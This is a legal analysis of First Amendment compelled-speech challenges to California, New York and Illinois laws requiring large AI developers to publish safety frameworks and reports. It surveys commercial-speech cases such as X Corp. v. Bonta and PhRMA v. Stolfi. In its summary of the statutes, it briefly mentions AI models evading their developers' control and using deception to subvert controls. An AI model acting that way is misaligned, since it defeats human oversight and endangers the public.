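# First Amendment challenges to laws that require AI developers to publish safety information

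## What the disclosure laws require and why the First Amendment applies

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish documents about the catastrophic risks of their models and how they limit those risks. The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, which includes the choice to stay silent. A developer that objects to a required document can therefore ask a court to block the law as compelled speech, which means words that the government forces a person or company to say or publish.

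As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to a safety-disclosure law. The closest pending case is a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over a different California statute about training data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling could undo transparency laws of every kind.

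### The three statutes

California moved first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, a year after the legislature passed a stricter bill that he vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The vetoed bill would have required developers to act against misuse of their models by others, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on policies and reporting, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). This approach is less burdensome for industry, but it relies more on duties to publish, which the First Amendment affects most directly.

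New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one close to California's. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Long passages are identical in all three laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized". A court ruling against one would therefore threaten the others, although a Ninth Circuit decision would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, which are in different federal circuits.

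A developer's duties under California's SB 53 depend on the computing power used to train its models and on its revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The law firm Akerman estimates that there are perhaps a dozen large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

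All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth more than $1 billion. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that evades the control of its developer or user, or that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Risk from information the model provides does not count if anyone could find that information elsewhere in similar form.

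### What developers must publish

The heaviest duty concerns the safety framework, which describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and the risks of using models internally. None of the laws prescribes the thresholds or the mitigations. But a developer must comply with whatever it has written, so the framework is partly a public statement and partly a set of promises that the state can enforce.

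California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This difference in wording could matter in court. Every state gives a developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version with a justification for the change. Justifying a change is closer to argument than describing a procedure is.

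Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include routine details such as a web address, a means of contact, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. A system card or model card, the technical document that developers often release with a model, meets this requirement if it contains the same information.

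Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties, describes material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected on policy grounds that Illinois would be requiring private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", in a statement that Akerman quotes. Subjectivity is also a First Amendment problem, because the most lenient test applies only to required disclosures that are factual.

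### What they must report to the state

Other documents go only to officials. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. According to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the legislature moved them to a confidential filing and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

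Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control of a model or theft of its weights if either results in death or injury. It also covers a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The states exempt these reports from their public-records laws.

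A developer may redact the published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can normally avoid liability for misleading statements by saying nothing, but these laws require developers to publish.

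| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Published; annual review | Published "in detail"; annual review | Published; annual review |
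| Transparency report | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Annual; summary and redacted report published |
| Internal-use risk summaries (large developers) | To the Office of Emergency Services | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services | To the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
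| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger |
| Statement of ownership and contacts (large developers) | None | Filed every two years | Filed every year |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Same | Same |
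| Maximum civil penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

Illinois's law takes effect in 2027, though Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, put the start of the whole law in 2028. The law does not require a framework until 2028, but it sets no later date for transparency reports. Read literally, it requires a large developer in 2027 to summarize assessments made under a framework that is not yet mandatory in Illinois. This may matter little in practice, because California and New York will already require a framework.

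### Why a duty to publish counts as compelled speech

The Supreme Court's best-known compelled-speech cases concern individual conscience. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court held that a public school could not make pupils salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. A safety framework is very different from a pledge, so *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) is the more useful precedent. North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached charities. The Court struck down the requirement, even though the figure was true and donors had good reason to want it. It reasoned that making speakers say what they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech, whether they must state facts or opinions.

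The First Amendment's protection against compelled speech also covers companies. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court sided with a utility that California regulators had ordered to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A developer could cite that case against the Illinois audit provision, which requires it to post an auditor's judgment of its conduct on its website. The analogy is imperfect because the developer chooses and pays its auditor, while the utility had to give space to a critic.

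*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) states the resulting rule that a government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. According to the National Law Review, xAI goes further in its training-data suit and argues that courts treat compelling speech no differently from restricting it. That description of the law is too broad. Companies must print ingredients on food and disclose their finances to investors, and Akerman likens the Illinois statute to the federal securities laws for this reason. Courts have mostly upheld such duties, but often by applying a lenient First Amendment test rather than by finding that the First Amendment doesn't apply.

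The First Amendment can also apply to confidential reports. Another California law required online businesses to prepare reports on risks to children for state officials, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit treated those reports as compelled speech even though the public would not have seen them. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk might face the same objection. An incident report that gives only a date and a short statement of what happened looks much safer from challenge.

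### Strict scrutiny as the starting point

A law is content-based if it singles out speech for its subject or message, and courts generally treat laws that dictate what a speaker must say as content-based. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, requiring the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that laws rarely survive this test.

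SB 53 lists topics and lets the developer decide what to write about them. California could argue that this distinguishes it from a law that makes a business post a notice written by the state, and the difference is real. But so far it has not been enough to avoid strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit, which applied that standard in 2024 to a law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation in categories the state had chosen.

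If a court applied strict scrutiny to a safety-disclosure law, the state could probably show a compelling interest, since few judges would deny that preventing mass death is one. It would have much more difficulty showing that the law is narrowly tailored. In *Riley*, the Court pointed out that North Carolina could itself publish the financial forms that fundraisers already filed with it. An AI developer could likewise argue that state agencies should collect the information they need and publish it themselves. In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. This helps the state by suggesting that the burden is modest, but it also helps developers by casting doubt on the need for compulsion. The legislature justified compulsion by saying that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently enough to protect the public, but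 California would need evidence of that.

Courts may apply one of two more lenient tests if the required document is commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a sale or market transaction. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Under the *Zauderer* test, the state may require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Because most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* and few laws survive strict scrutiny, the choice of test often determines the outcome.

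### How a challenge proceeds

A developer that faces a credible threat of enforcement can sue the state's attorney general without first breaking the law and waiting for a penalty. Large developers can probably show such a threat. Smaller frontier developers would have more trouble because, although they must publish transparency reports, the main penalty provisions in all three states apply only to large developers. A trade association could also sue on behalf of its members. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to Akerman, while the Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, opposed it or raised concerns.

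The challenger usually begins by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the law during the lawsuit. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In speech cases, the likelihood of success tends to decide the matter, since the Supreme Court has held that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms is irreparable harm. Delay can still weaken the request. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so a developer that has published its framework throughout would have to explain why it urgently needs an injunction now.

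A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction must predict who will win from limited evidence. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the district judge who refused xAI an injunction in March 2026 also saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would win later.

The challenger must show that the provision burdens protected speech and establish the other grounds for an injunction. The state must then justify the law under whichever test applies, including *Zauderer*. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court held that each side bears the same burdens at the preliminary injunction stage as at trial. So once a developer has shown that a law compels its speech, the state must persuade the judge that the law will probably satisfy the applicable test, and a shortage of evidence counts against the state.

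How much the challenger must prove also depends on how much of the law it challenges. In an as-applied challenge, a developer contests the law's application to itself. It might argue, for instance, that a particular summary forces it to endorse a view of risk it rejects. A facial challenge contests the law across all its applications. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on social media, made facial challenges harder. The court must first work out whom and what the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment. It can strike the law down only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not done this analysis.

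The analysis may be simpler for reporting duties. Later in 2024, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a requirement to prepare the same kind of report raises the same First Amendment issue for every business it covers. That reasoning fits well with a duty that applies in identical words to a dozen AI companies. New York's law is harder to challenge in one way, because it authorizes the new state office to consider additional publication requirements, and nobody can yet know what those would contain.

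Even a successful facial challenge might remove only part of a statute. All three laws are severable, so a court could strike the duty to summarize a model's catastrophic risks and leave in force the duty to state its release date. Under *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts generally cannot extend an injunction further than the plaintiffs need for complete relief, so an injunction may also help only the party that won it.

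For each provision, then, a court that reaches the First Amendment claim works through these questions in order:

1. Does the provision compel speech, or does it regulate conduct?
2. If it compels speech, is that speech commercial?
3. If the speech is commercial, does *Zauderer* govern, or the stricter *Central Hudson* test?
4. If *Zauderer* governs, is the disclosure purely factual and uncontroversial, and is it neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome?
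5. If *Zauderer* does not save the provision, can the state satisfy *Central Hudson*, or strict scrutiny where the speech is not commercial?

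## Deciding whether a required disclosure is commercial speech

A company that convinces a court that its required document is not commercial speech usually wins, because the court then applies strict scrutiny, and states often have no argument that their laws survive it. According to Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), California did not argue that its reporting law for social media companies could survive strict scrutiny. The dissent in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) noted that Oregon did not make that argument for its drug-price law either. In both cases, the main dispute was whether strict scrutiny applied.

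A state that convinces a court that a required disclosure is commercial speech must still satisfy *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*, and it can fail to do so. The trial judge in the Oregon case agreed that the drug-price reports were commercial speech but still struck down the requirement.

### The narrow definition and the *Bolger* factors

The Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to commercial speech in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), when it struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. It described the core of the category as speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction." A pharmacist's advertisement offering a drug at a stated price fits that description exactly, but most documents a company produces do not.

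*Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) dealt with a mixed case. A maker of contraceptives wanted to mail unsolicited advertisements, including pamphlets that promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning. A federal law prohibited the mailings, and the company argued that the educational material entitled the pamphlets to full protection. The Court classed them as commercial speech because of three features in combination:

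1. The company conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements.
2. They referred to particular products.
3. The company had an economic motive for mailing them.

No one feature was enough, and the Court added that later cases need not show all three. (The company won all the same, because the ban failed the lower standard for commercial speech.)

Lawyers still disagree about how firm the narrow definition is. In a Supreme Court brief supporting the drug companies, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI argues that the Court has "defined" commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, and cites *United States v. United Foods* (2001). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in xAI's own appeal, objected when xAI used the same quotation there, because the sentence in *United Foods* reads "usually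 defined" and xAI had omitted "usually." xAI has better support in *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993), where the Court called the proposal of a transaction "the test" for commercial speech.

Both the definition and the *Bolger* factors come from cases about advertising that companies wanted to publish, so they work badly for a document that a company would rather not write. A mandatory report is not an advertisement, and a company that writes one because the law requires it has no economic motive. If a court applied the factors strictly, it would find that nearly every mandatory report is not commercial speech, regardless of its content.

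### The Ninth Circuit's broader formula

Ninth Circuit judges treat the narrow definition as a starting point and look for a "common-sense distinction" between commercial and other speech. In *X Corp.*, Smith listed the cases in which the court had gone beyond the definition, which involved individually targeted solicitations, contract negotiations and warnings about retail products. He wrote that all of this speech communicates the terms of "an actual or potential transaction."

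The examples fit the formula only loosely. San Francisco required landlords to give tenants contact details for tenants' rights organizations before starting buyout negotiations. Berkeley required phone retailers to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure. Neither notice states a term of the deal, but both give one party information relevant to it. Koh added a 2003 case about a federal rule that made storm sewer operators teach the public to dispose of waste safely. The court in that case called the operators market participants, but it is hard to identify the transaction.

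The formula could therefore cover only the terms of a transaction, or any information that helps someone decide whether to enter one. *X Corp.* is closer to the first reading and *Stolfi* to the second.

### *X Corp. v. Bonta*: reports on content moderation

California enacted Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587) in 2022 for social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, each company had to send the state attorney general its terms of service and state whether they defined hateful or racist speech, extremism, false information, harassment and foreign political interference, supplying any definitions they contained. The legislature later added the distribution of controlled substances to these categories. Each company also had to describe its policies on each category and report how many posts it had flagged and removed, how often users had viewed or shared them,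 and how many of its decisions it had reversed on appeal. The penalty for a violation was up to $15,000 a day.

X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, asked for a preliminary injunction, but the district judge refused. He accepted that the reports did not easily fit the definition of commercial speech but applied *Zauderer* anyway, reasoning that companies only had to state their existing policies.

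The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024. Judge Smith found that the reports proposed no transaction, were not advertisements and served no economic motive of the companies. He allowed that a platform's existing terms and policies might be commercial speech, but found that the company's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were not. A platform's judgment about whether posts on election fraud are misinformation is a view on a political dispute, and in his account, writing that view into a policy does not make it commercial.

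California replied that the law only required transparency and did not make anyone adopt a view, since a platform with no definition of hate speech could report that it had none. Smith called this point immaterial, or at least not decisive. His answer is the least convincing part of the opinion. If a definition of hate speech may be commercial speech in the terms of service, it is not obvious why the same words would stop being commercial speech in a report. The better explanation is that California chose the categories. Because the state asked about hate speech and misinformation by name, any answer became a public position. Smith observed that even a company with no definitions would be criticized for moderating too little.

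The panel did not decide whether California could require companies to report their terms of service and enforcement methods without reference to named, controversial kinds of content. It distinguished Texas and Florida disclosure laws because neither required platforms to report on such content.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who had criticized the bill in the legislature, thought the court had reached a good result for the wrong reason. In his blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), he argued that the real problem with such laws is that they distort publishers' editorial choices. X Corp. had made a similar argument, but the panel declined to address it. This made the ruling useful to more companies, because any company can argue that its required report is not commercial speech. A decision about editorial judgment would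 have been of little use to a company that isn't a publisher, such as a drug maker.

California settled with X Corp. in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the category provisions. New York had already enacted a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which X Corp. challenged in June 2025 in *X Corp. v. James*. The federal court hearing that case must follow Second Circuit precedent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a Second Circuit decision on another New York social media law, *Volokh v. James* (2025), for the proposition that a state may require a company to disclose factual information about the terms on which it offers its services. New York could rely on that proposition, but X Corp. would respond that the Stop Hiding Hate Act requires companies to disclose opinions.

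### *NetChoice v. Bonta*: reports on risks to children

The Ninth Circuit decided *NetChoice v. Bonta* in August 2024, three weeks before *X Corp.* NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required online businesses to write a report on each service, product or feature that children were likely to use. The report had to identify any risk of "material detriment" to children from the business's data management practices, and the business had to plan how to reduce that risk. State officials could demand the report, but the public would not see it.

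California argued that the First Amendment did not apply to confidential reports to the government. The panel disagreed and held that the law compelled speech by making businesses "opine on potential harm to children." It was also troubled that the law, in its view, made businesses censors for the state by requiring them to decide which material was harmful and then act on that decision. The panel classed the opinions as noncommercial speech because they were unconnected to an economic transaction. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which the requirement probably failed.

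The act's text referred to data practices, but the panel focused on the part of the assessment about exposure to harmful content, and that reading strongly influenced the outcome. The panel also wrote that the reports required businesses to go beyond opinions "about their products or services" and take positions on controversial public issues. This leaves room to argue that a company's assessment of its own product's physical dangers is different, and California would want to make that argument for SB 53.

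When the case returned to the district court, Judge Beth Labson Freeman enjoined the whole act in March 2025, and California appealed.

### *PhRMA v. Stolfi*: reports on drug prices

Oregon's Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act of 2018 applies to drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply and rose in price by at least 10 percent in the previous year. The manufacturer must report the drug's price history, its time on the market, any generic versions, sales revenue, profit, the ten highest prices paid abroad, and the costs of making, marketing and distributing it. It must also report "the factors that contributed to the price increase." In its regulations, the state originally interpreted this to require a narrative explanation of every major financial and nonfinancial factor, but it made the narrative voluntary while the appeal was pending. Oregon posts the reports online but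 withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosing them.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's trade association, focused its challenge on the duty to explain price increases. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the whole reporting requirement, 2–1. Judge Koh held that the reports were commercial speech because they gave "product-specific economic information" about drugs on sale, and because buyers could use that information to negotiate with manufacturers. She reasoned that the information had no expressive meaning apart from the sale of the drug. She contrasted a manufacturer's distribution costs, which people debate only in connection with the product, with the definition of hate speech, which people debate whether or not they use social media.

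PhRMA objected that a company's reasons for raising a price are opinions. Koh replied that a company can state which factors it considered as a matter of historical fact. At oral argument, Oregon had said it would accept an answer as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return." Koh added that federal law already requires public companies to explain the aims of their executive pay, so information about internal decisions can be commercial too. The panel found that the law satisfied *Central Hudson* and did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

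Judge Carlos Bea, in dissent, accepted that Oregon could probably require the price history and sales figures. He would have applied strict scrutiny to the rest, because sellers do not normally tell customers how they arrived at a price. His example was that no buyer expects a Ford dealer to recite headquarters' forecasts of tariffs and competitors' prices. Under Bea's test, a disclosure is commercial if it resembles something people would otherwise say when proposing a sale. The majority answered that sellers often do explain price increases, citing a restaurant menu with a surcharge for the cost of eggs. A more important objection is that Bea's test has trouble with health warnings, which courts have treated as commercial speech even though sellers would rarely volunteer them.

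### What separates commercial disclosures from the rest

| Required statement | Source of the duty | Commercial speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Price history, time on the market, sales revenue | Oregon drug-price law | Yes, according to all three judges |
| Factors behind a price increase, production costs, profit | Oregon drug-price law | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Federal guidelines on phone radiation | Berkeley ordinance | Yes |
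| Contact details for tenants' organizations | San Francisco ordinance | Yes |
| Terms of service and enforcement methods | California AB 587 | Possibly; the panel did not decide |
| Whether and how the terms define hate speech, misinformation and similar content | California AB 587 | No |
| Risks to children from an online service | California children's code | No |

Who received the reports does not explain these results. Social media companies, online businesses and drug makers all had to give their reports to the state, and the reports on children, which were the most confidential, received strict scrutiny.

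A required disclosure is not commercial speech merely because consumers would find it useful. The district judge in *X Corp.* relied on many people's interest in knowing how a platform treats hate speech before they join it. On appeal, Judge Smith rejected that interest as a test by imagining a law that made a social media company disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some users would choose a platform on that basis, but he thought the state obviously could not obtain lower scrutiny for such a law by pointing to their interest.

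The distinction between facts and reasons is more promising, but *X Corp.* and *Stolfi* are hard to reconcile on it. In *X Corp.*, Smith treated a company's reasons for its policies as different in kind from the policies themselves. A year later, in *Stolfi*, Koh treated a company's reasons for its prices as commercial. The cases differ in the subject of those reasons, since platforms had to take positions on questions that are controversial in themselves, while drug makers had to explain their prices.

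If a politically controversial subject can make a disclosure noncommercial speech, controversy arguably matters at the wrong stage. Courts applying *Zauderer* already consider whether a disclosure is uncontroversial, so a challenger could use the same objection twice. Koh tried to limit this overlap. Drug prices are a controversial subject, but she relied on *Bolger* to hold that product information is still commercial speech when it is linked to a public debate. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to tie each disclosure to a product or service.

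### Whether a broad category would swallow protected speech

Almost everything a company does affects its products, so a broad definition of commercial speech could cover every corporate disclosure. Smith raised this concern in *X Corp.*, and xAI pressed it against *Stolfi* with examples of information consumers might want, such as how Hermès chooses which customers may buy a Birkin bag, whether Apple's suppliers follow labor laws, and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. xAI argues that if a state need only show that a disclosure concerns a product and reduces an "information asymmetry," virtually every disclosure law will pass, because any disclosure gives people information they lacked.

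*Stolfi* does contain limits. A required disclosure of managers' politics would still not count as commercial speech, since political affiliation has a meaning outside any sale, and neither would one of bankers' hours, which are not information about a product. The Hermès example is harder because how a company allocates a product looks commercial on Koh's reasoning. The limit would have to come from *Central Hudson* in that case. Koh accepted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and she relied on features of the drug market that handbags lack, including poorly informed buyers and a state that spent more than $1.3 billion on drugs in 2022 for people in its public health programs. xAI is right that the *Central Hudson* limit will be weak if courts accept a state's description of its purpose too readily.

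The examples reflect a disagreement about why the Constitution protects commercial speech. Supporters of a broad category start from *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*, which emphasized the consumer's interest in information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites the legal scholar Robert Post for the conclusion that required disclosure serves this interest and that the speaker's autonomy is not at stake in commerce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* takes a similar position, which is notable for a free-speech organization. Bea responded that the Supreme Court had protected listeners who wanted to hear from a *willing* speaker, a protection that does not obviously include a right to make someone speak.

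xAI would take that point further. It argues that the lenient tests apply only when a company is already advertising or selling, so that the state may add a fact to speech the company has chosen to make. On this view a freestanding report could never qualify, whatever it contained.

### Whether a narrow category would endanger ordinary reporting

Governments require an enormous number of reports. Manufacturers tell the Environmental Protection Agency about the chemicals they use, medical device makers report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, and public companies describe their executives' pay to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Agencies publish much of this information. Koh warned that these requirements would presumptively violate the Constitution if every such report counted as compelled speech and only a proposal to do business counted as commercial speech.

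She also thought the traditional tests would produce perverse results. If Oregon had made drug companies announce price increases in their television advertisements, those tests would have classed the announcements as commercial speech. A requirement to report the same facts in an annual filing, which burdens the company less, would have faced strict scrutiny. Bea had a good answer, which was that the test concerns content and not format, so a price increase is commercial wherever it appears. A court could therefore keep a fairly narrow definition of commercial speech without producing that anomaly.

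His answer does not protect reporting requirements that have nothing to do with a sale from strict scrutiny. Charities that sell nothing still file Form 990, a public annual return to the Internal Revenue Service that describes their mission, accomplishments and finances. Koh conceded that if courts presume every required report is compelled speech, the form would probably face strict scrutiny even under the Ninth Circuit's broader formula.

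That concession weakens the argument for a broad category, because even a broad definition of "commercial" would not protect all ordinary reporting. It better supports dropping the presumption. Koh favored applying strict scrutiny to a required report to the government only if it demanded a political or ideological statement. The Eighth Circuit had reasoned this way about a tax form for cash transactions, and the D.C. Circuit about investment managers' reports of their holdings. Koh believed that *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* would have had the same outcomes under this approach, since the laws in both cases required contested opinions. The panel did not adopt the approach, because Oregon won either way. PhRMA reads *X Corp.* as having already ruled it out.

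The approach would also help less with a law that makes a company publish a document itself. Koh treated that duty separately and described it as fairly well settled that strict scrutiny applies when a law dictates what a company must say, unless the speech is commercial. The level of scrutiny for a required safety framework on a developer's website would therefore still depend on the definition of commercial speech, even if the level for confidential filings no longer did.

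The Supreme Court may revisit that definition. PhRMA asked it to review *Stolfi* in February 2026, according to the docket, where the case is now named *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) after Oregon's current official. Oregon responded in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit had applied settled law and created no conflict among the circuits. On June 22 the justices asked the federal government for its views, as Moreno reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (2026). SCOTUSblog's page on the case lists the petition as pending. The petition's first question is whether reporting duties receive, and satisfy, intermediate scrutiny whenever they aim to correct product-specific "information asymmetries." The Supreme Court's answer would govern challenges in New York and Illinois as well as California.

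## Choosing between the Zauderer and Central Hudson tests

Once a court has classified a required disclosure as commercial speech, it must choose between the *Central Hudson* test and the more lenient *Zauderer* test. The Supreme Court devised *Central Hudson* in a case about a ban on advertising, and *Zauderer* in a case about a lawyer's advertisement that omitted information. Judges still disagree about which test applies when a state requires disclosure for a purpose other than preventing deception. The AI safety laws raise that question because their main purpose is to prevent disasters.

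### *Central Hudson*: a ban on promoting electricity

In December 1973, New York's Public Service Commission feared a winter fuel shortage and ordered electric utilities to stop advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It extended the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased, although utilities could still encourage customers to shift their use to off-peak hours. One utility sued and won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion set out four questions:

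1. Does the speech concern lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Is the state's interest substantial?
3. Does the regulation directly advance that interest?
4. Is the regulation no more extensive than necessary to serve it?

Nobody claimed that the advertisements were false or promoted anything illegal. Powell accepted the commission's two interests, conserving energy and keeping electricity rates fair, as substantial. The rate argument failed the third question because advertising would make rates less fair only if several other things also happened, a link Powell called "highly speculative." The conservation argument passed without any data because, Powell reasoned, a utility was unlikely to fight for the right to advertise unless advertising raised sales. But the ban failed the fourth question because it covered advertisements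 for heat pumps and other devices that might not increase total energy use, and the commission had not shown that a narrower rule would be inadequate.

Later decisions adjusted the last two questions. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that the fourth requires a reasonable fit between the law and its goal, not the least restrictive law possible. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), it made the third more demanding by requiring the state to show that the harm is real and that its rule will materially reduce it.

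Powell also suggested that New York's commission could instead have required advertisements to include information about the relative efficiency and expense of the service. He was proposing compelled speech as a milder alternative to a ban, and its purpose would have been to save energy, not to correct a deception.

### *Zauderer*: a line missing from an advertisement

Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, placed an advertisement in 36 newspapers in 1982. He offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, and told them that if they recovered no money, "no legal fees are owed by our clients." Ohio reprimanded him because the advertisement included a drawing of the device, gave legal advice, and did not mention that clients who lost might still have to pay court costs.

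In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the reprimand for the drawing and the advice because Ohio could not justify restricting that speech under the *Central Hudson* standard. But the Court upheld the reprimand for the missing statement about costs. Zauderer had argued that Ohio must meet the same standard for both. Justice Byron White answered that Zauderer had overlooked "material differences between disclosure requirements and outright prohibitions on speech."

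White reasoned that a ban keeps information from the public, whereas Ohio had only required lawyers to provide more of it. Because the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly for the value of its information to consumers, an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact about its services. White acknowledged that compelled speech can be as serious a violation as censorship, citing the flag-salute case, *Barnette*, but said that Ohio was not telling anyone what to believe about politics or religion.

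As courts now apply it, the test has these elements:

- The required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, and it concerns the speaker's own goods or services.
- The requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest. The interest in *Zauderer* was preventing deception of consumers.
- The requirement is not unjustified or so burdensome that it would discourage protected commercial speech.

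The state's burden is much lighter under *Zauderer* than under *Central Hudson*. Justice White wrote in a footnote that a court should not strike down a disclosure requirement merely because it can think of another way to achieve the goal, or because the requirement addresses only part of the problem. Ohio did not need a survey to prove that its residents confuse legal "fees" with "costs," because the Court considered the risk of confusion self-evident.

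Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the *Zauderer* majority "greatly overstates the distinction" between requiring speech and prohibiting it. He would have applied essentially the *Central Hudson* standard to disclosure rules.

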